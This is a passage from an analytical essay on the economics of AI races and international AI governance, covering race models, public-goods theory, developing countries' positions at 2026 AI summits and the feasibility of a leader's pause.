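Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much each month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 points, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule. The 0.75 is three times the interest rate because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The 7.5 comes from the incentive to win the prize.

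Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the chance under the common rule. The effect is smaller if developers already have to count all the danger they cause. That requirement alone lowers the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The two motives reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every gain from speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

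Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The prize explains less of the racing when the risk is lower, because developers then have less reason to slow down. Below a risk of about 11.8 per cent, they would choose the assumed racing speed or a faster one even without a contest. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff and would be higher if they did. In this model, the prize would therefore not be the cause of the race if the risk were 10 per cent.

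A larger prize also makes a race more dangerous. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing developers would put 8.4 per cent of their computing into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. If it made up three quarters, they would put in the maximum of 95 per cent, and the chance would rise to 81 per cent.

In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves little. If one developer alone adopted the common-rule pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal that six American companies signed in September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If the accord led every developer to use 25 per cent of its computing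 for safety, they would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent. With the same share of computing used for safety under a common rule, the chance would be 4 per cent.

Gan presents all these figures as a scenario, not as forecasts. The model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period, though such income would give developers a reason to move computing power from research to sales. It also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period ends.

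### From developers to governments

Gan models firms, which have less to lose than states. Suppose that each state in the race for 400 leaves the decision to a single developer worth 300. Going fast adds 100 to the developer's expected prize, and a 5 per cent risk of losing the whole firm is an expected loss of 15 for its owners. The developer would go fast even if that added 30 percentage points of risk. Its government, however, counts the country's full loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe.

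The state also gets less of the prize, since part of the profit goes to shareholders abroad. If 160 of the 400 stays in the country, going fast is worth 40 to the state and costs it 50. The state would then do better to hold its developer back, whatever its rival did.

Large rents may therefore influence governments mainly through the firms that hope to win them. A developer can lobby against limits or warn that they will benefit a foreign rival. The American technology industry already asks the US government for help abroad, as it did over India's royalty plan. Such pressure might lead governments to race even though their countries would be better off holding back.

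A government can impose a common rule on its own developers, but not on foreign ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. In the model, if the leader kept to the pace set by a common rule while the follower raced, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months. Much of the follower's early progress would come from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If both countries paused for 12 months but continued safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80 to 27 per cent.

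The countries in that second model compete for strategic control of AI, not commercial profits. Each values that control at 4 and everything else it would lose in a catastrophe at 1. Gan says no evidence guides either number. With the other figures unchanged, a country would gain by breaking a mutual pause only if it valued control at more than 2. As in the race for 400, the result depends on how much better it is to win than to lose, which nobody has measured for states.

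### People and language models in race games

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player in front when it ended won 100 points but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

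The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People played no more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. One reason may be that, in a nine-round game, a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and even in the riskiest group it brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

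An unplanned later analysis suggested that players reacted to each other. For players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled after a rival made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and it seemed not to hold for players who had just made an unsafe move.

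Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 22 and 33 per cent, and three Gemini models from Google between 73 and 83 per cent. Most of the models stuck to a few patterns of play, while the human players varied much more. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception. It chose unsafe development 54 per cent of the time and fitted no common pattern in about half of its games.

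It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. The description of the player's character also changed the results. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, but it took more risks when leading if the researchers described its executive as a risk-taker.

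Neither study varied the size of the prize or let the loser keep a share of it, so neither tests whether a larger prize makes people race harder. Players also risked only their own points, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people outside the race. The human results do support the argument's claim that unsafe moves provoke more unsafe moves, though the players had much less at stake than a government does.

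### How much of the prize is money

AI profits are still small for a country the size of the United States. Nvidia's operating profit of about $130 billion is roughly 0.4 per cent of American output. The 21 per cent corporate tax on it comes to about $27 billion, or half a per cent of federal revenue. A government that cared only about revenue would be foolish to accept even a small risk of catastrophe for that much money.

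Governments may be thinking of much larger future sums. Wossnig simulated a country that imports AI and assumed that the foreign owner's income equalled 13 per cent of that country's output. If American firms collected the same share of the rest of the world's output, they would take in about $11 trillion a year, more than a third of current US output. Nobody knows whether AI will earn that much, or whether one country's firms could keep it, but a government that thinks it possible has a large prize to race for.

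Money can also decide whether a state races without being its main motive. In the race for 400, a state goes fast when the gap between winning and losing is more than 200. Suppose the military advantage of winning is worth 150 and the commercial advantage 100. The state then races, but it would not if the two countries shared the profits equally. If the military advantage alone is worth 400, the state races however the countries divide the profits.

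## The view that concentrated rents leave other states no reason to join

Most of the 190 or so states that don't lead in AI import it. Supporters of this view think a state that earns almost nothing from AI has little reason to take on obligations under an agreement that mainly protects other countries' profits. The agreement might then fail because too few of these states joined, even if the United States and China agreed to hold back.

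### Why an importer might stay out

A state that imports AI may have less to lose if restraint fails. An accident that turned the public against AI would wipe out much of the value of Nvidia and the cloud firms, most of which belongs to the United States. An importer would lose a useful service but would also stop paying for it.

The importer might also earn money by hosting activity that members ban. A developer facing limits at home could offer to pay for land, electricity and freedom from government scrutiny. Overseas data centres earned income in a similar way by renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, a practice Washington wanted to stop.

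The last reason is resentment of rules that others wrote. In an experiment called the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. People reject offers of less than a fifth about half the time. Governments have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, but they also answer to voters who dislike being slighted.

Diplomats from developing countries mostly give this last reason. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, at a United Nations meeting in July 2026. G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) argued that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by those" with the greatest technological capabilities. The South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue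 on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". It also complained that poorer countries risk depending on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same meeting that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors put into AI infrastructure the year before. Lean (2026) reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that civil society groups from developing countries denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy.

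These speakers want a say in the rules and a share of the resources. They would also need the first two reasons to argue that their countries should stay out of a safety agreement.

### When an importer would join

Suppose a serious AI accident would cost a leading state 1,000 and an importer 200. If the importer joins a safety agreement, the risk of an accident falls by 1 percentage point, but enforcing the rules costs the importer 3. The importer's expected benefit from joining is 1 per cent of 200, or 2, so it stays out. The leader would have gained 10. The two states together miss out on a net gain of 9 because the importer considers only its own costs and benefits.

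Now suppose that each country's direct damage is 200 and the other 800 of the leader's loss is AI income that the accident would destroy. If the two countries shared that income equally, each would have 600 at stake. Joining would then be worth 6 to the importer, so it would join. Any stake above 300 would be enough, which means the importer would need only a little over an eighth of the income.

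But a state with more AI income also has more to lose from restraint. If the safety rules reduced everyone's AI income by 1 per cent, an importer with an AI income of 400 would lose another 4 by joining.

| Situation | Importer's stake | Gain from joining | Cost of joining | Importer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has all the AI income | 200 | 2 | 3 | Stays out |
| Income shared equally | 600 | 6 | 3 | Joins |
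| Income shared equally, rules cost 1% of it | 600 | 6 | 7 | Stays out |
| Leader has all the income, enforcement is cheaper | 200 | 2 | 1.5 | Joins |

A bigger share of the rents makes a state more willing to join only if its membership lowers the risk of losing that income by more percentage points than the percentage of the income the rules take. A country with no AI industry has little to regulate, so it gives up little by signing. Its low income from AI makes joining easier, though it also gives the country less reason to care.

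Hosting changes the calculation much more. If a developer offered the importer 5 to host a site outside the rules, joining would cost the importer 8, and even a stake of 600 would not be enough. The leader could use its own gain of 10 to outbid the developer, though such payments may not work in practice.

The importer's stake may also be small for reasons unrelated to AI profits. A country with a fifth of the leader's population and wealth would lose about a fifth as much in an accident that hurt both in proportion to their size. It would have the same reason to leave safety work to others.

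### Why wide agreements tend to be shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries would join an agreement that nobody can enforce. He concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource, and he explained the reasoning with an example in a later chapter for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

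Ten identical countries can each reduce their pollution. Each unit cut by any country is worth 10 to every country, and each further unit costs the country cutting it more than the one before. A country outside the agreement cuts until the next unit would cost it more than 10, which happens at 40 units. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. If the agreement has three members, a unit is worth 30 to them together, so each cuts 120 units.

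| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Net benefit to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Outsiders always do better than members, because they enjoy the same cleaner air and pay less for it. When there are two members, a third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 if it joined and 6,200 if it stayed out. Joining would add 3,000 to the cost of its own cuts, while the extra cuts by all four members would be worth only 2,400 to it. The agreement therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

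Members reward joining and punish leaving, since they cut more when the group grows and less when it shrinks. Their threat to cut less is believable because carrying it out is always in their own interest. But when one country of many leaves, the others lose so little that they have reason to reduce their own cuts only slightly, which is too small a punishment to keep anyone in.

Barrett found that nearly all countries can sign in some versions of the model, but only when full cooperation would be hardly better than no agreement. About 150 governments signed the climate and biodiversity conventions in 1992, and he asked whether these conventions merely codified what governments would have done anyway. If a global AI treaty covered only national strategies and voluntary reports, 150 governments might sign it too, but they would be less willing to sign a limit on training runs.

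Barrett's theory only partly supports the view that concentrated rents keep states from joining agreements. In his model, most countries free-ride even though they are identical and gain equally from cooperation. Sharing AI income evenly across 190 countries would give each such a small stake that none would have much reason to pay for safety.

He also notes that harsher punishments would change the result. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified states are an example. AI safety may also differ from pollution, where every country's cuts add up, because one outsider might undo what all the others achieve.

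### Holding out for better terms

In Barrett's model, countries decide whether to join an agreement but don't bargain over its terms. With an AI agreement, governments would disagree about where to set the computing threshold, who employs the inspectors and what the other states get in return. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats cooperation as two linked problems. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats.

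Patient states find it easier to keep a deal, as in the repeated race for 400, but Fearon pointed out that their patience also makes a deal harder to reach. If a deal will last for decades, better terms will bring benefits for decades, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. Unless one side gives in at once, the average delay in years is

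(x − y) ÷ (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

Here x and y are the shares the first state gets each year under its better and worse deals, out of a total of 1. The discount rate r measures how much less a benefit is worth if it comes a year later, and c₁ and c₂ are what the first and second states lose each year without a deal.

| Deals on offer | Discount rate | Yearly loss without a deal, each state | Average delay |
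|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 10% | 5 | 1 year |
| All or nothing | 2% | 5 | 5 years |
| All or nothing | 10% | 1 | 5 years |
| 60–40 or 40–60 | 10% | 5 | 10 weeks |

States take longer to reach a deal when they are patient, when they can live comfortably without one, or when the deals on offer are very unequal. If two deals both split the benefits almost evenly, the states have little to fight over. The complaint about AI rents is closest to the third condition, unequal deals.

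In a second version, each state knows only its own losses, and those with less to lose hold out longer. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state that loses 1.8 a year without a deal gives in after about 14 months, while one that loses 1.2 holds out for 11 years. If importing states have less at stake, they should hold out longest. But an importer that badly wants protection from AI accidents would accept poor terms, because no agreement would be worse.

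Fearon also found that when two states are equally strong, an unequal deal is harder to keep because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. Real negotiators can usually agree on terms between the two, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for that case. He also found that states settle sooner when a deal will matter for less time. An AI agreement that expired after three years would be easier to reach than a permanent one, because a state that disliked the terms could soon renegotiate them.

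### From Paris to Geneva

Safety dominated the first two global AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The next two had wider agendas. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, and Britain complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. Dozens of importing states signed while a leading state did not, which is the opposite of what the view predicts, although the declaration was not binding.

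At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for transparent safety rules and respect for countries' control of their data. Brazil complained that a few countries hold most of the world's computing capacity and asked for inclusive, multilateral governance, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026).

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, made the dispute between development and safety public. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building (help with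 skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

Guterres asked the meeting for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of testing them. Many delegations talked about access to AI instead. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared the national statements and found very little about where states could discuss AI's risks to peace and security. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme, and the one on which the scholars thought the meeting could produce commitments.

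The co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, saw broad agreement emerging among governments that AI is promising for development, that gaps in computing and skills persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. None of these four points limits advanced AI. This fits Barrett's prediction that wide agreements are shallow, and Fearon's prediction that governments that see no way to enforce a deal will settle for vague commitments or just keep talking.

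Governments might also put capacity first for reasons other than profit. Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai AI research institute and a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the ability to evaluate AI, audit its safety and help set standards (reported for Xinhua by 王 and 陈, 2026, in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A state without the ability to inspect data centres could not keep a promise to inspect them. In the joining example, training the importer's inspectors could lower its cost of joining from 3 to 1.5, and it would then join without any share of the rents.

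The disagreement also does not exactly follow the line between rich and poor countries. China is one of the two leading states, but its ambassador in Geneva called for digital sovereignty and a focus on capacity building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Beijing wants developing countries to support its own plans, so it gains by taking up their demands. Tanner and colleagues note that the American official who spoke emphasised adoption and economic growth. Importing states were therefore not the only obstacle to discussing limits.

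### Swing states

Some states can get offers from both the United States and China. The United States leads Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. China is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. Kazakhstan joined both within three weeks, according to *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

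Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity. Its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley", and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the AP that "we don't want this binary choice". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, calls such countries swing countries and thinks the rivalry between the United States and China gives them power.

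The rivalry between the United States and China may not leave other countries free to choose for long. The US State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) is more hopeful. It concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that most countries cannot be fully independent in AI, but need not depend on the United States or China.

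Kazakhstan's strategy is good evidence that states without much AI income bargain hard for benefits, but weak evidence that they would shelter dangerous projects, because the investors came for power and minerals, not to escape safety rules. Neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese organisation asks its members for restraint. Pax Silica's June summit produced a joint statement in favour of growth, and participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues described the Chinese organisation as more for show than a source of clear commitments.

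Competition between the blocs could still make it harder to bring swing states into a safety agreement. Suppose Washington makes its chips conditional on safety inspections, and Beijing offers computing power without inspections. A swing state will take Beijing's offer unless Washington's chips are much better. If Washington and Beijing agreed to require the same inspections, swing states could not avoid them by switching suppliers, and would lose most of their bargaining power over safety.

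Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry that the US–China contest could turn such offers into a tool of influence over the countries that accept them, and that developing countries might end up shut out of AI governance. In that case, the offers would secure access without removing the resentment.

### Conditions and refusals

The Group of 77 has come close to making its cooperation on safety conditional on material help. At a preparatory session in New York in May 2026, the group told the organisers that discussions on accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" with concrete efforts to close technological divides. It asked for technology on preferential terms, better access to finance and investment in infrastructure. It also objected to standards that many countries lack the capacity to implement.

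The group set a condition but did not refuse. At the Geneva meeting, it called safe and trustworthy AI, transparency and human oversight essential, and asked for support so that all countries could put them into practice. It had no binding limit to reject, because the Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs. The two countries that refused in Paris were rich, and neither was protesting about the division of profits.

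The evidence from AI therefore shows what governments ask for, but not what they would do if a real agreement offered them nothing. A state that wants computing power or money has a motive to exaggerate its willingness to stay out, and Fearon's model explains why it can convincingly prove that willingness only by holding out.

In public health, a government has withheld a safety measure because of how the gains would be shared. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The samples helped every country watch for a pandemic. In 2011 the organisation's members adopted a framework that asks vaccine makers for money and a share of their products in return for access to samples.

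Indonesia had something other states needed and could not get elsewhere, so its position was more like that of Taiwan or the Netherlands in AI than that of an ordinary importer.

### Whether importers' consent matters

Most states have no such leverage over the leaders. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so they could limit most big training runs without other countries' agreement. The US government can also regulate the data centres that American firms own abroad.

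In the joining example, the importer's membership lowered the risk by one percentage point. The membership of a country with no large data centres might lower it by only a hundredth of a point. The leader would then gain 0.1 instead of 10 if the country joined, and would hardly care if it stayed out.

This reply is convincing for limits on the largest training runs, as long as such runs need chips that few countries have. It is weaker for the countries with the remaining tenth of the capacity, especially if developers move there to escape the limits. Kazakhstan's consent may matter little now but a lot once its data centres are running. Importers would also have to cooperate if an agreement covered how people use AI, because each country's police and regulators would have to stop criminals who misuse a model that anyone can download.

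The states whose consent matters are therefore a fairly small group of data-centre hosts and chip suppliers, most of which already earn something from AI.

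## The view that concentration makes agreement easier

If an agreement needs only a few states, the concentration of AI may make it easier to reach. Four arguments support this view. First, few governments have to agree. Second, the country that earns most from AI also has the most to lose from a disaster, so it may pay for safety even if no other country does. Third, a dominant country can set rules and make others follow them. Fourth, a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

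### Fewer parties

Two states have one relationship to negotiate, ten have 45, and 190 have nearly 18,000. With few states, each government can also watch the others more closely and tell more easily who broke the rules.

Barrett's pollution example supports this argument. With ten identical countries, only three join the agreement, and it achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. With only two such countries and the same costs and benefits, both join and achieve all of it. Each gets 800 if both are members and 600 if either leaves.

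The countries Barrett describes aren't rivals, though. The race for 400 took only two states, because each did better by going fast whatever the other did. Two racers are still better than ten, since developers in Gan's model of competition race harder when there are more of them.

Even a few parties can fail to agree if they are very different. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, compares two villages with four farmers each. In one village, each farmer has four sheep on a pasture that can feed 12, so they can all cut back to three. In the other, the farmers own three sheep, six sheep, some sheep of a larger breed and an elephant. The animals eat 200 units of grass a day, but only 140 grow. The farmer with three sheep says he already uses less than a quarter of what the pasture can provide. The elephant's owner says his animal earns far more from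 its grass than any sheep. The pasture dies because each farmer defends a principle that spares his own animals, and they never agree on cuts.

The United States and China could have the same argument about computing power. If both froze their capacity, the United States would stay far ahead, since it has added about seven times as much capacity as China since 2022. Under an equal ceiling, the United States would have to make nearly all the cuts, while a ceiling based on population would allow China about four times as much as the United States. Zeckhauser saw a similar dispute over the climate. In 2011 the United States emitted two and a half times as much greenhouse gas per person as China, but only a quarter as much per dollar of income.

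### Paying for safety alone

A public good is something that everyone can use, whether or not they paid for it, without leaving less for others. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually provide too little of such goods, because each member hopes that others will pay. He called the exception a privileged group, in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost itself.

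*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this idea to NATO. Suppose that Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence on its own, and Little Atlantis would buy 30. If they ally, Little Atlantis gets 100 units free, more than it would ever buy, and can stop spending. Real allies don't stop completely, partly because they spend some of the money they save on extra defence. But in 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence, West Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal spent more than its size would suggest, at 7.7 per cent, which Zeckhauser attributes to its colonies. He recalls that his and Olson's superiors had hoped for an argument that would persuade the allies to pay more, and were disappointed.

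Research on AI safety could follow the same pattern. Suppose a disaster would cost all countries a total of 3,000, and five research projects, costing 5 each, would lower the risk by 2, 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. Everyone can use the results, and each country pays for a project only if it would gain more than 5 from it. All five are worth doing for the world as a whole.

| Who would bear the loss of 3,000 | Largest stake | Projects that one country would fund |
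|---|---|---|
| One country bears all of it | 3,000 | 5 |
| Two countries bear half each | 1,500 | 4 |
| A leader bears 1,000 and ten importers 200 each | 1,000 | 3 |
| Eleven countries bear equal shares | 273 | 1 |

A country with a stake of 1,000 values the third project at 6 and the fourth at 4, so it funds only the first three. That is still better than an equal division, where only the first project is worth its cost to any country, and each country would rather another paid for it.

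The argument is weaker if safety research also makes AI more powerful. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures may involve advancing capabilities, which puts sharing safety results in conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous abilities. A leading country might then pay for the research but keep the results from its rival.

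Leading states don't seem to be spending enough on AI safety research. According to Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called for global funds for safety and verification research. They said the funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

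Whether one country can provide safety alone depends on how countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases. With an ordinary public good, the efforts add up. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest effort counts, as on an island where each resident builds one section of the sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

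Barrett applied the distinction to international problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but smallpox remained a danger to all until every country had stopped it. Rich countries helped pay for vaccination in poorer ones.

AI safety includes all three. A method for detecting deception in a model needs to be discovered only once, if the discoverer publishes it. Reports of accidents and misuse add up, because each country sees different cases. Protection against theft is closer to a weakest link, because if five developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief can target the one with the weakest security.

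Suppose a disaster would cost a leader 1,000 and an importer 200, and adopting a safety measure costs a country 4. The table shows how much the risk falls if each country considers only its own interests.

| How the efforts combine | Stakes of 1,000 and 200 | Stakes of 600 each |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort: one country's measure lowers the risk by 1 point | 1 point | 1 point, if one country pays |
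| Total effort: each country's measure lowers it by half a point | 0.5 points | 0 |
| Weakest link: the risk falls by 1 point only if both act | 0 | 1 point, if each trusts the other to act |

In the best-effort case, the leader gains 10 and pays 4, so it acts whatever the importer does. When both have 600 at stake, either would pay if it had to, but each might wait for the other. In the weakest-link case, the importer would gain only 2 from a measure that costs 4, so it does nothing, and the leader's measure is then useless. The leader would have to pay the importer at least 2 to take part.

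Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested in the laboratory the prediction that people free-ride most on best-shot goods and least on weakest-link goods. The results strongly confirmed it. Free-riding on a best-shot good does little harm if somebody has enough at stake to provide it. Nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good, because anyone who shirks lowers the result for themselves too. The danger there is a participant who cares too little about the result to contribute enough.

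Concentration helps in one way, by leaving fewer weak links. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 4 per cent with two developers and 18 per cent with ten. But the number of developers able to build a given model grows over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. By then, an agreement between two governments would leave out many possible weak links.

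### A dominant state that sets the rules

In the 1970s the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so severe because Britain could no longer keep the world economy stable and the United States did not want to. He concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer", as Webb and Krasner (1989) recount in *Hegemonic stability theory*. Such a country would keep its market open during recessions, lend in a crisis and supply a currency that others could use. Smaller countries would leave the job to others, because their own efforts would make little difference. Political scientists call this idea hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon being a state far more powerful than the rest.

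A country that dominated AI could require safety inspections of anyone who wanted its chips, cloud services or best models. The United States already decides who may buy advanced chips, but so far it has used that power to stay ahead of China, not to enforce safety rules.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the dominant state provides something useful to everyone, while in the coercive version it forces others to contribute. Both assume that the benefits are public goods and that states cannot act together without a dominant state. Snidal thought the second assumption was probably false. His models showed that when a dominant state declines, the result can be better for the group as a whole and more fairly divided.

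The research example shows how that could happen. The leader valued the fourth project at 4 and would not pay 5 for it. No single importer with a stake of 200 would pay the remaining 1, because the project was worth only 0.8 to each. If one importer's stake grew to 500, it would value the project at 2. The leader could then pay 3.5 and the importer 1.5, and both would gain.

Webb and Krasner compared the theory with events after 1945. The American share of OECD output fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 39 per cent in 1975. Supporters of the theory had expected trade barriers and instability to return as American power declined, but trade kept growing faster than output, and governments loosened their controls on foreign investment. The theory can explain this only if the United States was still a hegemon, which is possible, since its economy in 1984 was almost twice as large as the Soviet Union's,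 the next largest.

Webb and Krasner also noted that only countries in the American camp had opened their economies to each other, while the Soviet bloc stayed outside. The United States could probably impose safety rules on countries that depend on its chips and cloud services, but those rules would not cover China, whose restraint matters most.

A very strong leader may also attract fewer partners. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modelled a dominant state that asks every member of a coalition for the same level of effort. If one member shirks, all members stop cooperating for a while. A small state's own effort hardly changes the total, so it joins only if the leader asks for little. In the simulations, larger leaders formed coalitions with fewer members, each of which did more.

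A narrow coalition with strict rules would suit limits on the largest training runs, which few countries can carry out. It would do less about weak links, because the countries with the least at stake would stay out.

### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is well ahead can use some of its lead for testing and safety research, while a country with a rival close behind risks losing its place by doing the same. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when their capabilities differ more, which supports this argument.

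In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examined how long a leader could stop. The follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. The leader can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up, because diffusion slows as the gap closes.

In a simplified version of the model, the leader is 100 points ahead when it stops. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap narrows, adding only 6.6 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and near the end most of the gain comes from the follower's own research. Catching up therefore takes 12 months.

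In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. But a leader that pauses alone has to restart just as its rival catches up. These figures also assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff period. If each country's programme stays dangerous until it completes that period, the leader's pause reduces the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

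Some ways of slowing down can be worse than not slowing down. Under a monthly limit on risk, the leader would slow down most towards the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower would have time to catch up, and the chance of a global catastrophe would rise from 80 to 97 per cent.

A leader can also lengthen the pause by guarding its research. Halving the rate of diffusion would give it about three more months. A government that wants to be able to slow down therefore has a reason to share less with other countries.

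### Time to catch a cheat

Unequal capability also makes a joint pause easier to enforce. If the follower secretly resumes work, it needs time to catch up, and the leader can use that time to discover the violation and restart its own programme. Gan calls this period the response window.

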